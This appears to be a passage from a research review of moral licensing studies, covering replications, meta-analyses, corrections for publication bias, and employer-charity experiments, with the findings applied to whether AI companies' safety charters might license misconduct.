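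Mazar and Zhong reported in 2010 that people who bought environmentally friendly products later cheated more and shared less. The finding drew wide attention. Urban and colleagues repeated the cheating experiment, both in a very close copy and in versions with altered methods. Xiao and colleagues report that in these repeats, buying green products did not make people more likely to cheat. Other researchers have studied licensing within a single area, asking whether one environmentally friendly act licenses people to skip the next. *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* (2021) reports that a preregistered retest of one such experiment found no evidence of this effect.

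The evidence from recalled deeds is no better. After Conway and Peetz's study of recent and distant conduct, Rotella and Barclay asked people to recall their own conduct in an online experiment published in 2020, but failed to produce licensing. A different team repeated two of Rotella and Barclay's tests of charitable giving and found consistency in both. Perhaps recalling a good deed leads people to think about why they did it, which is the kind of abstract thinking that is supposed to favor consistency. But that explanation could be offered for almost any failed retest of this kind, and it would need its own experiment.

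### Promised and imagined good deeds

A safety charter is a promise, so experiments on intended deeds are more relevant to it than experiments on past ones. Some of the best known are by Khan and Dhar (2006), who ran the study of luxuries and necessities described earlier. Their participants only imagined volunteering for community service, and they made no real purchases. Choosing a luxury also isn't wrong, so the experiment shows at most that people become more indulgent.

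Cascio and Plant tested prospective licensing with a more serious second task, judging job applicants. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Moral Licensing or How Charity Can Help Ruin the World* (2018) reports that people who expected to take part in a fundraiser or give blood were more likely to pick a white candidate over a Black one. Because these participants believed they would really do the good deed, the experiment resembles a charter more closely than Khan and Dhar's does. Nobody seems to have published a large retest of it.

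Other researchers have reported similar effects. In a talk reviewing the literature, Donnelly cites a 2014 experiment by Cojoc and Stoian in which people who expected to give to charity cheated more beforehand, and a 2011 experiment by Brown and colleagues in which imagining a donation also increased cheating. Chatelain and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who had imagined doing something for the environment were less willing to do similar things afterward.

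The few retests have not supported these results. Donnelly and a large team repeated an experiment like Khan and Dhar's, in which people imagined having volunteered and then chose between a luxury and a necessity. The team reported neither licensing nor consistency for this retest, so it presumably showed neither. They also repeated an experiment from Chatelain and colleagues' paper, perhaps not the one about imagined acts, and found consistency.

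The experiments also test a weaker kind of promise than a charter. The participants' plans were private or informal, and nobody could hold them to account for dropping them. A company publishes its charter, uses it to recruit and sometimes gives outsiders power to enforce it. People who have made a public promise may feel more bound by it than people who have only pictured themselves doing good. So far, the claim that promises license misconduct rests on a handful of small studies and has weaker support than the claim that past good deeds do.

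### An audit of randomly chosen experiments

Researchers usually choose famous or surprising experiments to repeat. These may be less reliable than the rest, so the failures above may make the field look less reliable than it is. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing experiments at random.

The team began with 224 articles, which included papers covered by the 2015 review by Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg or by Mullen and Monin's review, and later papers that cited the Blanken review. Two people read each article and kept only experiments that tried to induce licensing and could run online. That left about 110 experiments from 53 papers. The team put the papers in random order and assigned them to 22 students in a doctoral seminar at Berkeley. If a paper contained several suitable experiments, they picked one at random. They skipped experiments that would have taken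 too long or whose papers gave too little detail.

Each student repeated one experiment, and a second student checked the survey and the analysis. The students registered their methods in advance, kept as close as they could to the original materials and recruited 2.5 times as many participants as the original study. That multiple comes from the statistician Uri Simonsohn, who showed that if the true effect is zero, a retest of this size will usually establish that any effect is too small for the original experiment to have had a reasonable chance of detecting.

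The team dropped one experiment from the main results because the meaning of its materials had changed over the years. For some of the other experiments, the original prediction was licensing under one condition and something different under another, and the team counted each of these as two findings. There were 25 findings in all.

| Result | Original experiments | Retests |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
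| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No reliable effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% of findings that showed licensing amounts to two of 25, one of them only marginally significant, and the 20% that showed consistency amounts to five. If good deeds had no effect, 25 tests would produce about one significant result by chance, in either direction, so two licensing results are not much more than chance would produce. Five consistency results are harder to attribute to chance, but they came from only four papers, all on charitable giving or the environment.

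The one clear licensing result has some bearing on companies. In an experiment by Berger and colleagues (2020), people who earned money through an online platform with a social purpose later reported less of their taxable income. Earning money through the platform seemed to be enough, even though the participants hadn't founded it or given anything up for it. But a single success among 25 findings could easily be luck, and it would need a retest before anyone relied on it.

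The effect was smaller in the retest than in the original for 20 of the 25 findings, and it went in the same direction for 16. If either direction were equally likely, 16 or more would match about 11% of the time, so the 16 matches are at best weak evidence that some of the original effects were real but small.

Donnelly also reports that the original experiments had low statistical power. If each effect were as large as first reported, the median experiment would have had a 58.6% chance of detecting it. If the effects were only as large as the retests suggest, the median chance was 11.1%. Since 73% of the original findings showed licensing, either the researchers were very lucky or other experiments that did not show it went unpublished.

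The retests had limited power too. If an original experiment had 50 people per group and its retest had 125, the retest would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35, but only about a 20% chance of detecting one of 0.14, the size Ebersole and colleagues found. Detecting an effect that small with 80% power takes about 800 people per group. The audit therefore can't rule out small licensing effects, but it does show that the published experiments greatly exaggerated how large and how common the effect is.

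Some of the chosen experiments also have a doubtful connection to moral licensing. In one, researchers asked Christians to pray before deciding on a donation, and in another they told people that lottery money came from a casino. Several compared a good deed with a bad one, although the definition the team meant to follow requires a neutral group. A supporter of the theory could reasonably object that retesting a weak experiment is little help in judging a strong one, but no one has an agreed list of the strong ones. Donnelly recommends that researchers establish a single reliable demonstration before extending the idea. The team presented these results in a 2024 talk and doesn't appear to have published a full paper, so other researchers can't yet check the individual retests in detail.

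All the audit's retests took place online, where nobody watches the participants. Rotella and colleagues argue that so many online retests have failed because people license themselves mainly in front of others. If they are right, licensing could still occur in a boardroom, where executives know one another's records. But the argument doesn't explain every result. Blanken and colleagues' first two retests failed in a laboratory, though participants sat at separate desks or in cubicles. The men in Monin and Miller's first experiment seemed to license themselves even in an anonymous survey. A convincing test would repeat one experiment with and without an audience, with hundreds of people in each group.

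### How observers judge people with a good record

Observers can license misconduct by condemning it less when the wrongdoer has a good record. This leniency doesn't require any change in how wrongdoers see themselves. In the study by Effron and Monin described earlier, participants judged an executive's misconduct less harshly when the executive had done good works, unless the misconduct was blatant and in the same area.

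*Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* (Ran, Hou and colleagues, 2022) found a large effect among students at Peking University. In the first experiment, 355 students read about Li, who hacked into other players' accounts in an online game, tampered with their data and gave stolen accounts to friends. Half had first read that Li had raised nearly 800,000 yuan for earthquake victims through online campaigns. On a seven-point scale of condemnation, they averaged 4.75 and the others 5.85, an effect size of 1.41. In a second experiment with 170 students, the averages were 4.81 and 5.71.

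Ran and colleagues take this as evidence for credits over credentials, because even the students who knew about the campaigns rated Li's behavior on the condemning side of the scale. They seem to have thought that a good person had done something wrong. Hacking is hard to interpret innocently, though, so credentials had little chance to affect the ratings. A third group in the second experiment read that Li had previously paid people to post fake praise for an online shop. These students condemned the hacking slightly more than students who knew nothing about Li, but the difference wasn't reliable.

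Observer leniency may be so much larger than self-licensing because it is partly a sensible inference about character, as in the earlier calculation, and because the condemnation scale included questions about Li as well as about the hacking. Ran and colleagues report the same pattern when they analyze the two kinds of question separately. But students who read two short stories about a fictional person could hardly avoid comparing them, and in real life people who hear about a wrong may not think of a good deed from years ago.

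In another experiment, Ran and colleagues led participants to identify with the victim, the perpetrator or a bystander. Those who identified with the victim were less forgiving. The researchers also cite work in which employees were more tolerant of an abusive supervisor who had behaved morally in the past.

A good record can also make a wrong look worse. In 2017 Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and Rand proposed that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal, because someone who condemns a vice seems to promise not to practice it and so gains an unearned good reputation. In their experiments, participants were much less critical of hypocrites who had admitted to sometimes committing the offense they condemned. By this reasoning, a company that criticizes its rivals as reckless would be judged more harshly when it takes a similar risk, and it could soften that judgment by admitting in advance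 that it will sometimes take such risks.

Research on executive pay suggests that both leniency and the charge of hypocrisy occur outside the laboratory. *CEO hypocrisy*, a working paper, covers 2,882 chief executives of 1,868 large American companies from 1992 to 2007. The researchers estimated each executive's normal pay from the company's size and performance and the executive's time in the job, and counted anything above that as excess. They then found roughly 12,500 press articles about the executives' pay. A computer program classified about a third of these as negative because certain hostile words appeared near the executive's name and a mention of pay. Human readers agreed with the program about three-quarters of the time.

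Overpaid executives attracted more negative coverage if their companies were known for charitable giving. The authors argue that philanthropy and pay both concern how fairly money is shared, so a company that gives to the poor while overpaying its chief executive looks hypocritical. Good works in other areas seemed to reduce negative coverage. The authors expected strong policies on diversity and the environment to earn moral credits, because they have little to do with pay. They expected generous treatment of employees to work as a credential, because high pay at the top looks less greedy in a company that pays everyone well. They report evidence for both.

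The same division would apply to an AI company known for its safety mission. Journalists and regulators might be more forgiving of a labor dispute there than at another company, and less forgiving of a dangerous release. But newspapers may have other reasons to write about philanthropic companies. Large donors seek publicity, and a reporter who already knows a company from its charity events may be quicker to notice what it pays its chief executive.

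Vergne, Wernicke and Brenner (2018), in *Signal Incongruence and Its Consequences*, also found that philanthropic companies drew more media disapproval when they overpaid their chief executives. Those companies were then more likely to reduce the excess. Unusually high pay tends to fall toward normal, but this should happen at all companies, so it would not explain the difference. In INSEAD Knowledge's *When Doing Good Garners Bad Press*, Wernicke adds that outsiders may take sudden or unusually generous philanthropy as a sign of a bad conscience.

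## How large the effect is across all studies

Experiments on moral licensing have had conflicting results, so researchers have averaged them in meta-analyses, which give more weight to the more precise experiments, mostly the larger ones. The first two meta-analyses estimated the average effect at about 0.3. Later ones, which accounted better for missing studies, estimated it much closer to zero, except perhaps when someone is watching.

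### The early averages

Blanken and colleagues combined 91 comparisons, with 7,397 participants in total, and found an average effect of 0.31. The comparisons averaged about 81 participants, or 40 per group. If the true effect is 0.31, an experiment that small has only about a 28% chance of detecting it. They recommended much larger samples. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, but they found no other feature of the experiments that explained why results varied.

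Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), in *Moral licensing: a culture-moderated meta-analysis*, averaged 106 results and found an effect of 0.32, with a plausible range from 0.23 to 0.41. They left out experiments on promised good deeds, so their average is of little use for judging charters. The effect was 0.51 in North America, 0.24 in Western Europe and −0.37 in Southeast Asia. They had expected more licensing in countries where people consider religion and unselfishness important, and their own survey figures suggested Thailand was one. But all five Southeast Asian results came from Thailand and pointed toward consistency rather than licensing. Those five results came from the same 111 people, so they amount to one experiment. Rotella and colleagues later found no reliable difference between North America and Europe, and warned that cultural comparisons are hard to interpret because laboratories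 in the same region often use similar methods.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, checked the data behind both averages and found several errors. The most serious arose because Mazar and Zhong had mistakenly reported standard errors as standard deviations for their experiment on green shopping and cheating. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so with 40 people per group it is more than six times smaller. Dividing the difference between the group means by the standard error instead of the standard deviation turned an effect of about 0.5 into one of more than 3. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had also entered the experiment twice, as 3.19 and 3.55. By their published weights, those two entries contributed about 0.05 of their 0.32 average.

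Kuper and Bott corrected the errors, removed a few experiments that didn't test licensing in the usual sense, and merged results that shared participants or a control group. That left 76 independent results with an average effect size of 0.27.

### Correcting for missing studies

The meta-analyses by Blanken and colleagues and by Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch both included some unpublished experiments, but nobody can find them all. Donnelly points out that this leaves meta-analyses vulnerable to publication bias. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch tried to rule this out by calculating that it would take 4,531 missing null results to make their average effect statistically insignificant. But that calculation assumes the missing results average zero. If the true effect is zero and journals prefer positive results, the missing results will average less than zero, and far fewer would be enough.

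Kuper and Bott instead used two methods that estimate what the average would be without publication bias. The first, PET-PEESE, compares the effects found in small and large experiments. These should be the same on average, but publication bias tends to make the effects in published small experiments larger.

To apply the method, researchers plot each result against its standard error, which is larger for smaller experiments, and draw the line that fits best. They then follow the line down to a standard error of zero, which represents an imaginary experiment with unlimited participants. Kuper and Bott's line was

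expected effect = −0.05 + 1.36 × standard error.

An experiment with 44 participants has a standard error of about 0.30, so the line predicts an effect of 0.36. With 625 participants, the standard error is about 0.08 and the predicted effect is 0.06. The corrected estimate is the line's value at a standard error of zero, which is −0.05, with a plausible range from −0.26 to 0.16. If this estimate had been reliably different from zero, Kuper and Bott would have refitted the line using the square of the standard error, which works better when there is a real effect.

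The second method, a selection model, relies on the threshold for statistical significance. Researchers estimate three numbers together: the average true effect, how much true effects vary, and how likely a nonsignificant result is to be published compared with a significant one. Suppose a given true effect should produce significant results in 30 of every 100 experiments, but a collection contains 30 significant results and only 35 nonsignificant ones. About half of the expected 70 nonsignificant results are missing, so the researchers give the 35 they have roughly double weight. Kuper and Bott used this method to estimate an effect of 0.18, with a range from 0.06 to 0.29.

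Both estimates are imprecise, and both are compatible with values between 0.06 and 0.16. Imprecision doesn't explain the whole disagreement. The two methods gave nearly the same result for European experiments (0.10 and 0.11), but for North American ones they gave −0.13 and 0.31, and the ranges around those two estimates don't overlap.

PET-PEESE lowers the estimate whenever small experiments show larger effects, whatever the reason. This pattern could arise without bias if researchers who expect a small effect recruit more people. Kuper and Bott doubt that this happened here, because nobody knew which conditions would produce larger effects, and several of the largest studies were retests of small ones. PET-PEESE can also overcorrect, especially if researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that worked.

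The selection model's estimate depends on the *p*-value threshold it assumes. Kuper and Bott first used the conventional threshold of 0.05, below which a result at least that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. But some licensing researchers had counted weaker results as support. When Kuper and Bott assumed a looser threshold, between 0.10 and 0.30, the corrected effect fell to about 0.05 or less and the model fitted the data better. They tried this only after seeing the two methods disagree, so the result is suggestive but doesn't count as a proper test.

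Neither method has a perfect record. The selection model did best in simulations, but they used data generated to match its assumptions. PET-PEESE did well on ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it. A meta-analysis had estimated that effect at 0.62, while PET-PEESE gave an estimate of about zero. Two large retests then found no effect. Kuper and Bott conclude that the average licensing effect is very small and that even 0.18 may be too high.

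### Wrongs, missed good deeds and requests for help

The early meta-analyses were also biased because they included only experiments in which the researchers had predicted licensing, which left out most of the research that found consistency. Ferguson and colleagues included any experiment that compared a good deed with a suitable control condition, whatever the researchers had expected, and gathered 217 results from 31,242 people. The average effect was 0.04, but this combines kinds of experiment that found opposite effects.

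| What the second task measured | Results | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Doing something wrong, such as cheating | 67 | 0.25 |
| Failing to do good, such as giving less | 109 | 0.03 |
| Response to a larger request for help (foot-in-the-door) | 37 | −0.44 |

Ferguson and colleagues base their conclusion that licensing is reliable only for wrongs on the first row, but "reliable" seems too strong. The average there was 0.25 or 0.24, depending on how they handled related results, with a range of 0.15 to 0.33 for the 0.24 figure. Their own corrections for missing studies reduced the average to −0.04 with PET-PEESE and 0.004 with a selection model. They don't take the corrected figures as the true effect, because such corrections can be far off, but they advise other researchers to assume that the effect is smaller than 0.25.

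The consistency effect in foot-in-the-door experiments held up better. PET-PEESE gave no sign of bias, and the selection model changed the average only from −0.44 to −0.47. However, many of these experiments are old and small, unpublished ones from the 1970s would be hard to find, and Ferguson and colleagues know of no large retest. Participants in these experiments also do the first good deed because someone asks them to. An AI company that agrees to a regulator's modest request for safety information might become more willing to grant a larger one, but a company that writes a charter on its own initiative is not responding to a request.

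The category of wrongs is also very broad and includes ambiguous hiring tasks like Monin and Miller's. Ferguson and colleagues re-examined the 67 results and judged that 21 involved an ambiguous act and 36 a clear wrong. They couldn't classify the other ten. Only five results concerned a clear wrong in the same area as the good deed, and their average was 0.01, with a plausible range of −0.43 to 0.41. A safety-minded company that knowingly released a dangerous model would be committing this kind of wrong, and the experiments provide almost no information about it.

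If licensing is stronger for wrongs than for missed good deeds, temptation might be the reason. Van de Ven and colleagues, whose suggestion Ferguson and colleagues discuss, suggest that people use past good deeds as an excuse when they want to do something wrong. Cheating brings in money, whereas not donating only saves it, so cheating may create a stronger wish for an excuse. Commercial pressure to release a model would presumably create an even stronger one. But no one has tested this explanation by varying the size of the reward, and Rotella and colleagues found little sign that licensing is stronger for wrongs. They rated how clearly each second act reflected on a person's character. The average effect was 0.18 for the clearest category, which included cheating, and 0.15 for the next, which included donations, before any correction for publication bias.

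### Being watched

Rotella and colleagues published what appears to be the most recent meta-analysis. They mainly asked whether licensing depends on having an audience, which the reputation account predicts but the self-image account does not.

Two trained coders rated how closely other people had observed the participants in each experiment. Participants who were alone in a laboratory or online counted as unobserved. Those who shared a room with people who weren't watching them counted as partly observed. Those who, for example, gave their answers directly to the experimenter counted as explicitly observed. The coders agreed almost perfectly, but they could classify only 119 of the 155 results because some papers gave too little detail.

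| Observation | Results | People | Average before correction | Average after correction (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 (−0.08 to 0.00) |
| Partial | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.05) |
| Explicit | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 (0.00 to 0.79) |

To correct for publication bias, Rotella and colleagues fitted 36 statistical models to each group of results. Half of the models assumed that licensing exists and half that it doesn't. Some assumed no publication bias, and the others corrected for it in one of eight ways, including versions of both methods that Kuper and Bott had compared. Rotella and colleagues then averaged the models, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. This avoids having to choose one correction, but it doesn't remove the weaknesses the corrections share. The corrected average for all 155 results was −0.02.

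The Bayes factor measures how many times better the data fit the models with an effect than the models without one. For explicitly observed participants, it was 9.14. Someone who had given licensing a 50% chance in this setting should raise that to 9.14 / (9.14 + 1) = 90%, and a skeptic who had given it a 10% chance should move to about 50%. For unobserved participants, the Bayes factor was 0.11, so the data fit the models without an effect about nine times better.

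An effect of 0.51 is substantial. A randomly chosen person from the good-deed group would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 64% of the time. But the range reaches zero, because someone who first considered an effect and no effect equally likely would still give no effect a 10% chance after seeing the evidence. Rotella and colleagues repeated the analysis with six other sets of starting assumptions and got estimates from 0.22 to 0.47. Under one set, the evidence slightly favored no effect.

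The small size of the observed experiments is a more serious concern. They had about 50 people per result, compared with about 219 for the unobserved ones. With 25 people per group, a difference has to be at least about 0.57 to be statistically significant. The uncorrected average of 0.65 is just above that, as one would expect if researchers had published mainly the experiments that worked. Rotella and colleagues found only weak evidence of publication bias in this group, but it's hard to detect in 11 results. They also note that the 11 results agreed closely, though this could happen if only results above the threshold were published.

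Researchers also didn't assign observation at random across these experiments. An experiment in which participants speak to the experimenter probably differs from an online survey in its tasks, participants and year. In-person experiments had an average effect of 0.30 and online ones 0.09, again before correction. Even among unobserved participants, the average was 0.25 in person and 0.06 online, though that difference fell just short of significance. Rotella and colleagues suggest that a laboratory makes people feel observed even when nobody is watching. But laboratory experiments may also have larger effects because they tend to be older and followed looser research practices. Rotella and colleagues didn't rate the experiments' quality, so they can't rule this out. In their favor, explicit observation still predicted larger effects when they controlled for location and publication status,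 and location no longer did.

Experiments that varied the audience have produced conflicting results. According to Ferguson and colleagues, Kristofferson and colleagues found licensing only when both the good deed and the later act were public, while Greene and Low found it only when the later act was private. Monin and Miller found it whether or not the second audience knew about the first act. Ferguson and colleagues also compared experiments that had one audience for both tasks with those that seemed to have two, and found no reliable difference. The reputation account predicts a difference, since a new audience wouldn't know about the good deed. However, many participants in that comparison may not have felt watched by anyone.

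For companies, the finding about observation is the most promising evidence in this literature, since executives make important decisions in front of colleagues. But the observers in the experiments were usually strangers who had met the participant minutes earlier. Rotella and colleagues mention only one study that found licensing among friends, and they think licensing may work differently between people who know each other.

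The evidence on promised good deeds is even weaker. Rotella and colleagues had only the five results mentioned earlier, and their average of 0.53 is not corrected for publication bias. The differences between types of first task were also small enough to be due to chance.

### How many participants a test needs

These estimates imply very different sample sizes. For an experiment with two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual significance threshold requires about

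2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²

people per group. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

| Assumed effect | Where the estimate comes from | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | Rotella and colleagues, explicit observation, corrected | 60 |
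| 0.31 | Blanken and colleagues, uncorrected | 163 |
| 0.18 | Kuper and Bott, selection model | 485 |
| 0.11 | Ferguson and colleagues, all experiments except foot-in-the-door, uncorrected | 1,300 |

Even a carefully planned retest can be too small if its sample size is based on an inflated average effect. The online retest in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* had 940 participants, enough for a 95% chance of detecting the effect expected from an earlier meta-analysis. But with roughly 310 people in each of its three groups, it had little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.11.

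An experiment on observation would cost less. Researchers could randomly assign people to do a good deed or a neutral task, with or without an audience. If the effect is 0.51 with an audience and −0.01 without one, about 116 people in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the difference is half as large, each group would need about 465. A few cooperating laboratories could recruit either number, although bringing people in to be watched costs more than an online survey.

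Researchers can't test mission-locked AI companies this way because only a handful exist. Even if licensing were as strong in companies as it is estimated to be in observed individuals, a study would need about 60 mission-locked AI companies and 60 otherwise similar ones.

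## Experiments in which an employer does good or declares a value

Researchers can't randomly assign missions to companies, but they can hire people for a short job and vary what they tell the workers about their employer. Several teams have told workers that the employer gives to charity and then observed how they behaved. Others have described a company's values or diversity policies to managers and students and asked them for decisions or opinions. These experiments test vicarious licensing, which Rotella and colleagues left out of their meta-analysis. The experiments' results conflict, partly because the employers' good deeds and the workers' opportunities to cheat differed so much between studies.

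### A gift to UNICEF and a transcription job

In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 1,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where employers pay for small online tasks. The workers, who didn't know they were in an experiment, had to transcribe German texts from images, some of which List and Momeni had blurred. According to Nautilus' *Why Doing Good Makes It Easier to Be Bad*, workers received 10% of their pay up front and could collect the full fee for a text by marking it as illegible. They could therefore cheat by taking the advance and leaving, or by marking a readable text as illegible.

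Some workers also read that the employer would give UNICEF's education programs a sum equal to a percentage of its wage bill. Some of these workers were also told that the gift was "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". When the employer gave to charity, 24% more workers shirked. List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which workers who felt they were doing good could excuse themselves for doing less work.

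The 24% is a relative increase, so the effect is smaller than it sounds. If 30 of every 100 workers would have shirked anyway, about 37 did, which is an effect size of about 0.15. If only 16 would have, about 20 did, and the effect size is about 0.10. Both are close to the 0.14 that Ebersole and colleagues found when they repeated Monin and Miller's experiment on sexist statements.

In an earlier version, a 2017 working paper, List and Momeni reported different figures, with more than 3,000 workers and a 20% increase in shirking. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, an account of that version, adds that the increase was 30% among workers who read that the gift was made on their behalf. The quality of the finished transcriptions didn't change significantly.

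In the working paper's second experiment, List and Momeni shifted part of the wage to charity. Shifting 5% raised cheating by 25%, and shifting 29% raised it by 53%. This pattern fits licensing, because a larger gift should provide more moral credit, but people who earn less may also feel entitled to do less. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need another group whose wages fell by the same amount without a gift.

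### Phone calls, honor codes and false bonus claims

In a working paper, *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2018) reported the opposite result. They hired 697 people on Mechanical Turk to make five market research calls for a fictional eyewear company. Workers had a survey to give to anyone who answered and a message to leave if nobody did. Burbano and Chiles secretly owned all five phone numbers and made sure nobody answered, so an honest worker would report leaving five messages. Each worker's script included a different extension number to read out, so the researchers could tell who had left which message. Workers could lie by reporting calls they hadn't made. They could also invent survey answers, which earned a 25-cent bonus per call.

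Some workers read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in a developing country for every pair it sold. The rest read that customers who bought one pair got a second free. Burbano and Chiles also asked some workers in each group to sign an honor code, a one-sentence pledge to report their calls accurately and honestly.

More than 60% of the workers lied at least once. In the fullest statistical model, those who read about the charitable gifts misreported an average of 0.65 fewer of their five calls, and those who signed the honor code misreported 0.54 fewer. Combining the two reduced misreporting little further. A comparison that didn't adjust for the workers' characteristics gave a *p*-value of 0.07 for the charitable message, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Neither treatment reduced false bonus claims, which took more effort and were harder to excuse.

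*Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2022), the article the same researchers eventually published, reports a new and much larger experiment. In it, 3,907 people on Mechanical Turk worked for a start-up company, entering information into the contact forms on five interior designers' websites. They could then earn bonuses by phoning the designers. The researchers ran the websites and controlled the phone numbers, so they again knew who had done the work.

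Some workers read that the company tried to be honest, ethical and fair. Others read that it believed in giving back to the community and so donated 5% of its profits. A third set read neither message. Half of each set also read that the company would review a random 5% of the jobs. Each of the six groups had about 650 workers.

| What workers read about the company | Skipped at least one website | Claimed at least one false bonus |
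|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| It is honest and fair | 20.4% | 7.6% |
| It gives 5% of profits | 18.8% | 8.7% |
| It checks some work | 19.8% | 6.9% |
| It is honest and fair, and checks some work | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| It gives 5% of profits, and checks some work | 18.5% | 6.0% |

Misconduct was lower with every message, but some of the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Without the threat of checking, the message about donations lowered the share of workers who skipped a website by 3.2 percentage points, with a plausible range from 7.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher. Burbano and Chiles report larger and more reliable reductions after adjusting for differences between workers. But one of those adjustments was for how long each worker took to finish the job, which can distort the comparison because shirking saves time.

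If donations had raised shirking by 24% here, as they did in List and Momeni's experiment, the share of workers who skipped a website would have risen from 22.0% to about 27.3%. That is well outside the range that is plausible given the simple percentages. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a licensing effect of that size among these workers, but weaker evidence that the employer's donations made them more honest.

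Burbano and Chiles also found that the messages about values did little to reduce false bonus claims once workers expected checks. They suggest that the threat of checks made workers feel distrusted. Among workers who read about the checks, 72.3% agreed that the employer trusted its workers, compared with 78.1% of the others. Even so, the groups that expected checks made the fewest false claims. On these figures, a company that adds enforcement to its declared values may lose some of the goodwill they created, but it doesn't end up with more misconduct.

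The benefit of the messages came mainly from the third of workers whose characteristics, such as a low approval rating on the site, made misconduct most likely. The messages made almost no difference among the rest, so an employer that has already recruited careful people may gain little by telling them about its values.

### Whose good deed it was

Burbano and Chiles attribute the conflict between their results and List and Momeni's to who gets credit for the gift. In List and Momeni's experiment, shirking rose significantly when the message said the gift was on behalf of the workers, but the increase was not significant when the employer announced the gift as its own. Burbano and Chiles argue that workers license themselves with deeds that feel like their own, while an employer's good deed makes them feel they owe the employer better behavior.

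Their working paper includes some support for this. They asked roughly 200 full-time American employees to imagine making the calls for the eyewear company. Those who read about the free glasses for children weren't more likely to agree that they would be doing good by working there, so they had gained little personal credit that could excuse a lie. They also weren't less likely, on average, to say that they would lie. Those who agreed that the company was doing good seemed more honest, and those who disagreed seemed less honest. But the employees gave their opinion of the company after saying whether they would lie, and people who have just admitted that they might cheat a company have a reason to think less of it.

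The 2022 experiment also found that workers who reported an average or above-average amount of volunteering and giving were 3 percentage points more likely to skip a website and 4 points more likely to claim a false bonus. Workers who had just cheated might have exaggerated their good works to feel better, so Burbano and Chiles surveyed the same people four months later under a different employer's name. The pattern held among the 1,956 who replied. The workers' own good deeds may have licensed the cheating, but Burbano and Chiles acknowledge that people who lie about phone calls may also lie about how much they give to charity.

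The wording explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A significant effect with one wording and a nonsignificant effect with another can easily arise by chance, even when the true effects are the same. List and Momeni would need to show a reliable difference between the two groups of workers. The experiments also differed in more than wording, because they used different jobs and methods of payment.

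If the wording matters, AI companies could produce either effect with the same mission. A recruiter who tells engineers that they personally are making AI safe for humanity gives each one a good deed to feel proud of. If a manager tells them that the company has bound itself to a benefit trust and expects them to live up to that commitment, the message is closer to those in Burbano and Chiles's experiments.

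### Other reasons for the conflict

In List and Momeni's experiment, many of the workers who took the 10% advance and left may have lost interest rather than set out to cheat, since they gave up the other 90% of their pay. In *The Hidden Benefits of CSR* (2023), a later experiment with a similar design, Grieder, Kistler and Schmitz found that 15% of workers accepted the job and then quit before finishing. These workers had not yet heard about the employer's good works. The figure was 16% in List and Momeni's group without a charitable message.

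Charitable messages can also reduce effort for reasons unrelated to morality. Chicago Booth describes an experiment by Cassar and Meier, who asked about 3,000 temporary workers to write advertising slogans and then offered various incentives to write a second set. When the employer offered a donation, 52% completed the second set, compared with 61% without one. Cassar and Meier think workers dislike charity that seems meant to get more work out of them. A worker who does less for this reason isn't using the donation as a moral license. In List and Momeni's experiment, some workers may have wondered why an employer that paid so little for transcription was giving money to UNICEF.

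The opportunity to cheat also differed. List and Momeni's workers already had some money. Burbano and Chiles's workers had to submit a report and wait for payment, and an employer who caught them cheating could reject the work and damage their approval rating. Workers with more to lose may have been more open to a message about values, or just less tempted to cheat. Only an experiment that varies these differences one at a time could show which of them matter. Rodermans (2020) has posted data from another Mechanical Turk experiment on misconduct and licensing, and combining it with the data from these experiments could help.

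### When employers give, workers give more

Grieder and colleagues tested whether an employer's donations to charity make workers more or less generous with their own money. They hired 2,365 people on Prolific, a site similar to Mechanical Turk, to look up the phone numbers of small Swiss companies. After the job was over, some workers read that the employer gave 10% or 40% of its wage bill to the World Wildlife Fund. The message came only then so that it couldn't affect the work or who stayed to finish it. Everyone received an extra dollar and could donate any part of it to the same charity.

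Workers who had heard about the employer's gifts donated 26 cents on average, compared with 21 cents among those who had not. The share who gave anything was also higher, at 46.4% compared with 38.5%. The effect size is about 0.14 toward consistency, roughly as large as List and Momeni's effect toward licensing. Whether the employer gave 10% or 40% of its wage bill made no significant difference.

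Another group read that the phone numbers would help a project to reduce companies' energy use. These workers had done some good themselves, and they rated the job as more meaningful. If people's own good deeds license them to be less generous, these workers should have given less than workers who had heard nothing. They gave slightly more, 24.6 cents, though the difference could be due to chance. This counts against Burbano and Chiles's explanation, but the workers learned about the benefit only afterward and may not have felt that they had chosen to do good.

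In 2022, Grieder and colleagues tested whether the employer's gift had worked as an advertisement for the charity. Among 1,156 new workers, some could give only to a different charity from the one the employer supported. Donations again rose by about 27%, and workers gave as much to the other charity as to the employer's. The employer seems to have set an example of giving in general. But some workers may have donated because they guessed that an employer who had just described its own donations wanted them to.

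Burbano (2019), in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, likewise found that a message about an employer's charitable giving made workers on two online platforms more willing to do extra work. These experiments and Grieder and colleagues' study measured generosity or effort rather than wrongdoing. Because the meta-analysis by Ferguson and colleagues suggests that licensing, if it exists, is weaker for missed good deeds than for wrongs, these results contradict List and Momeni's less directly than Burbano and Chiles's do.

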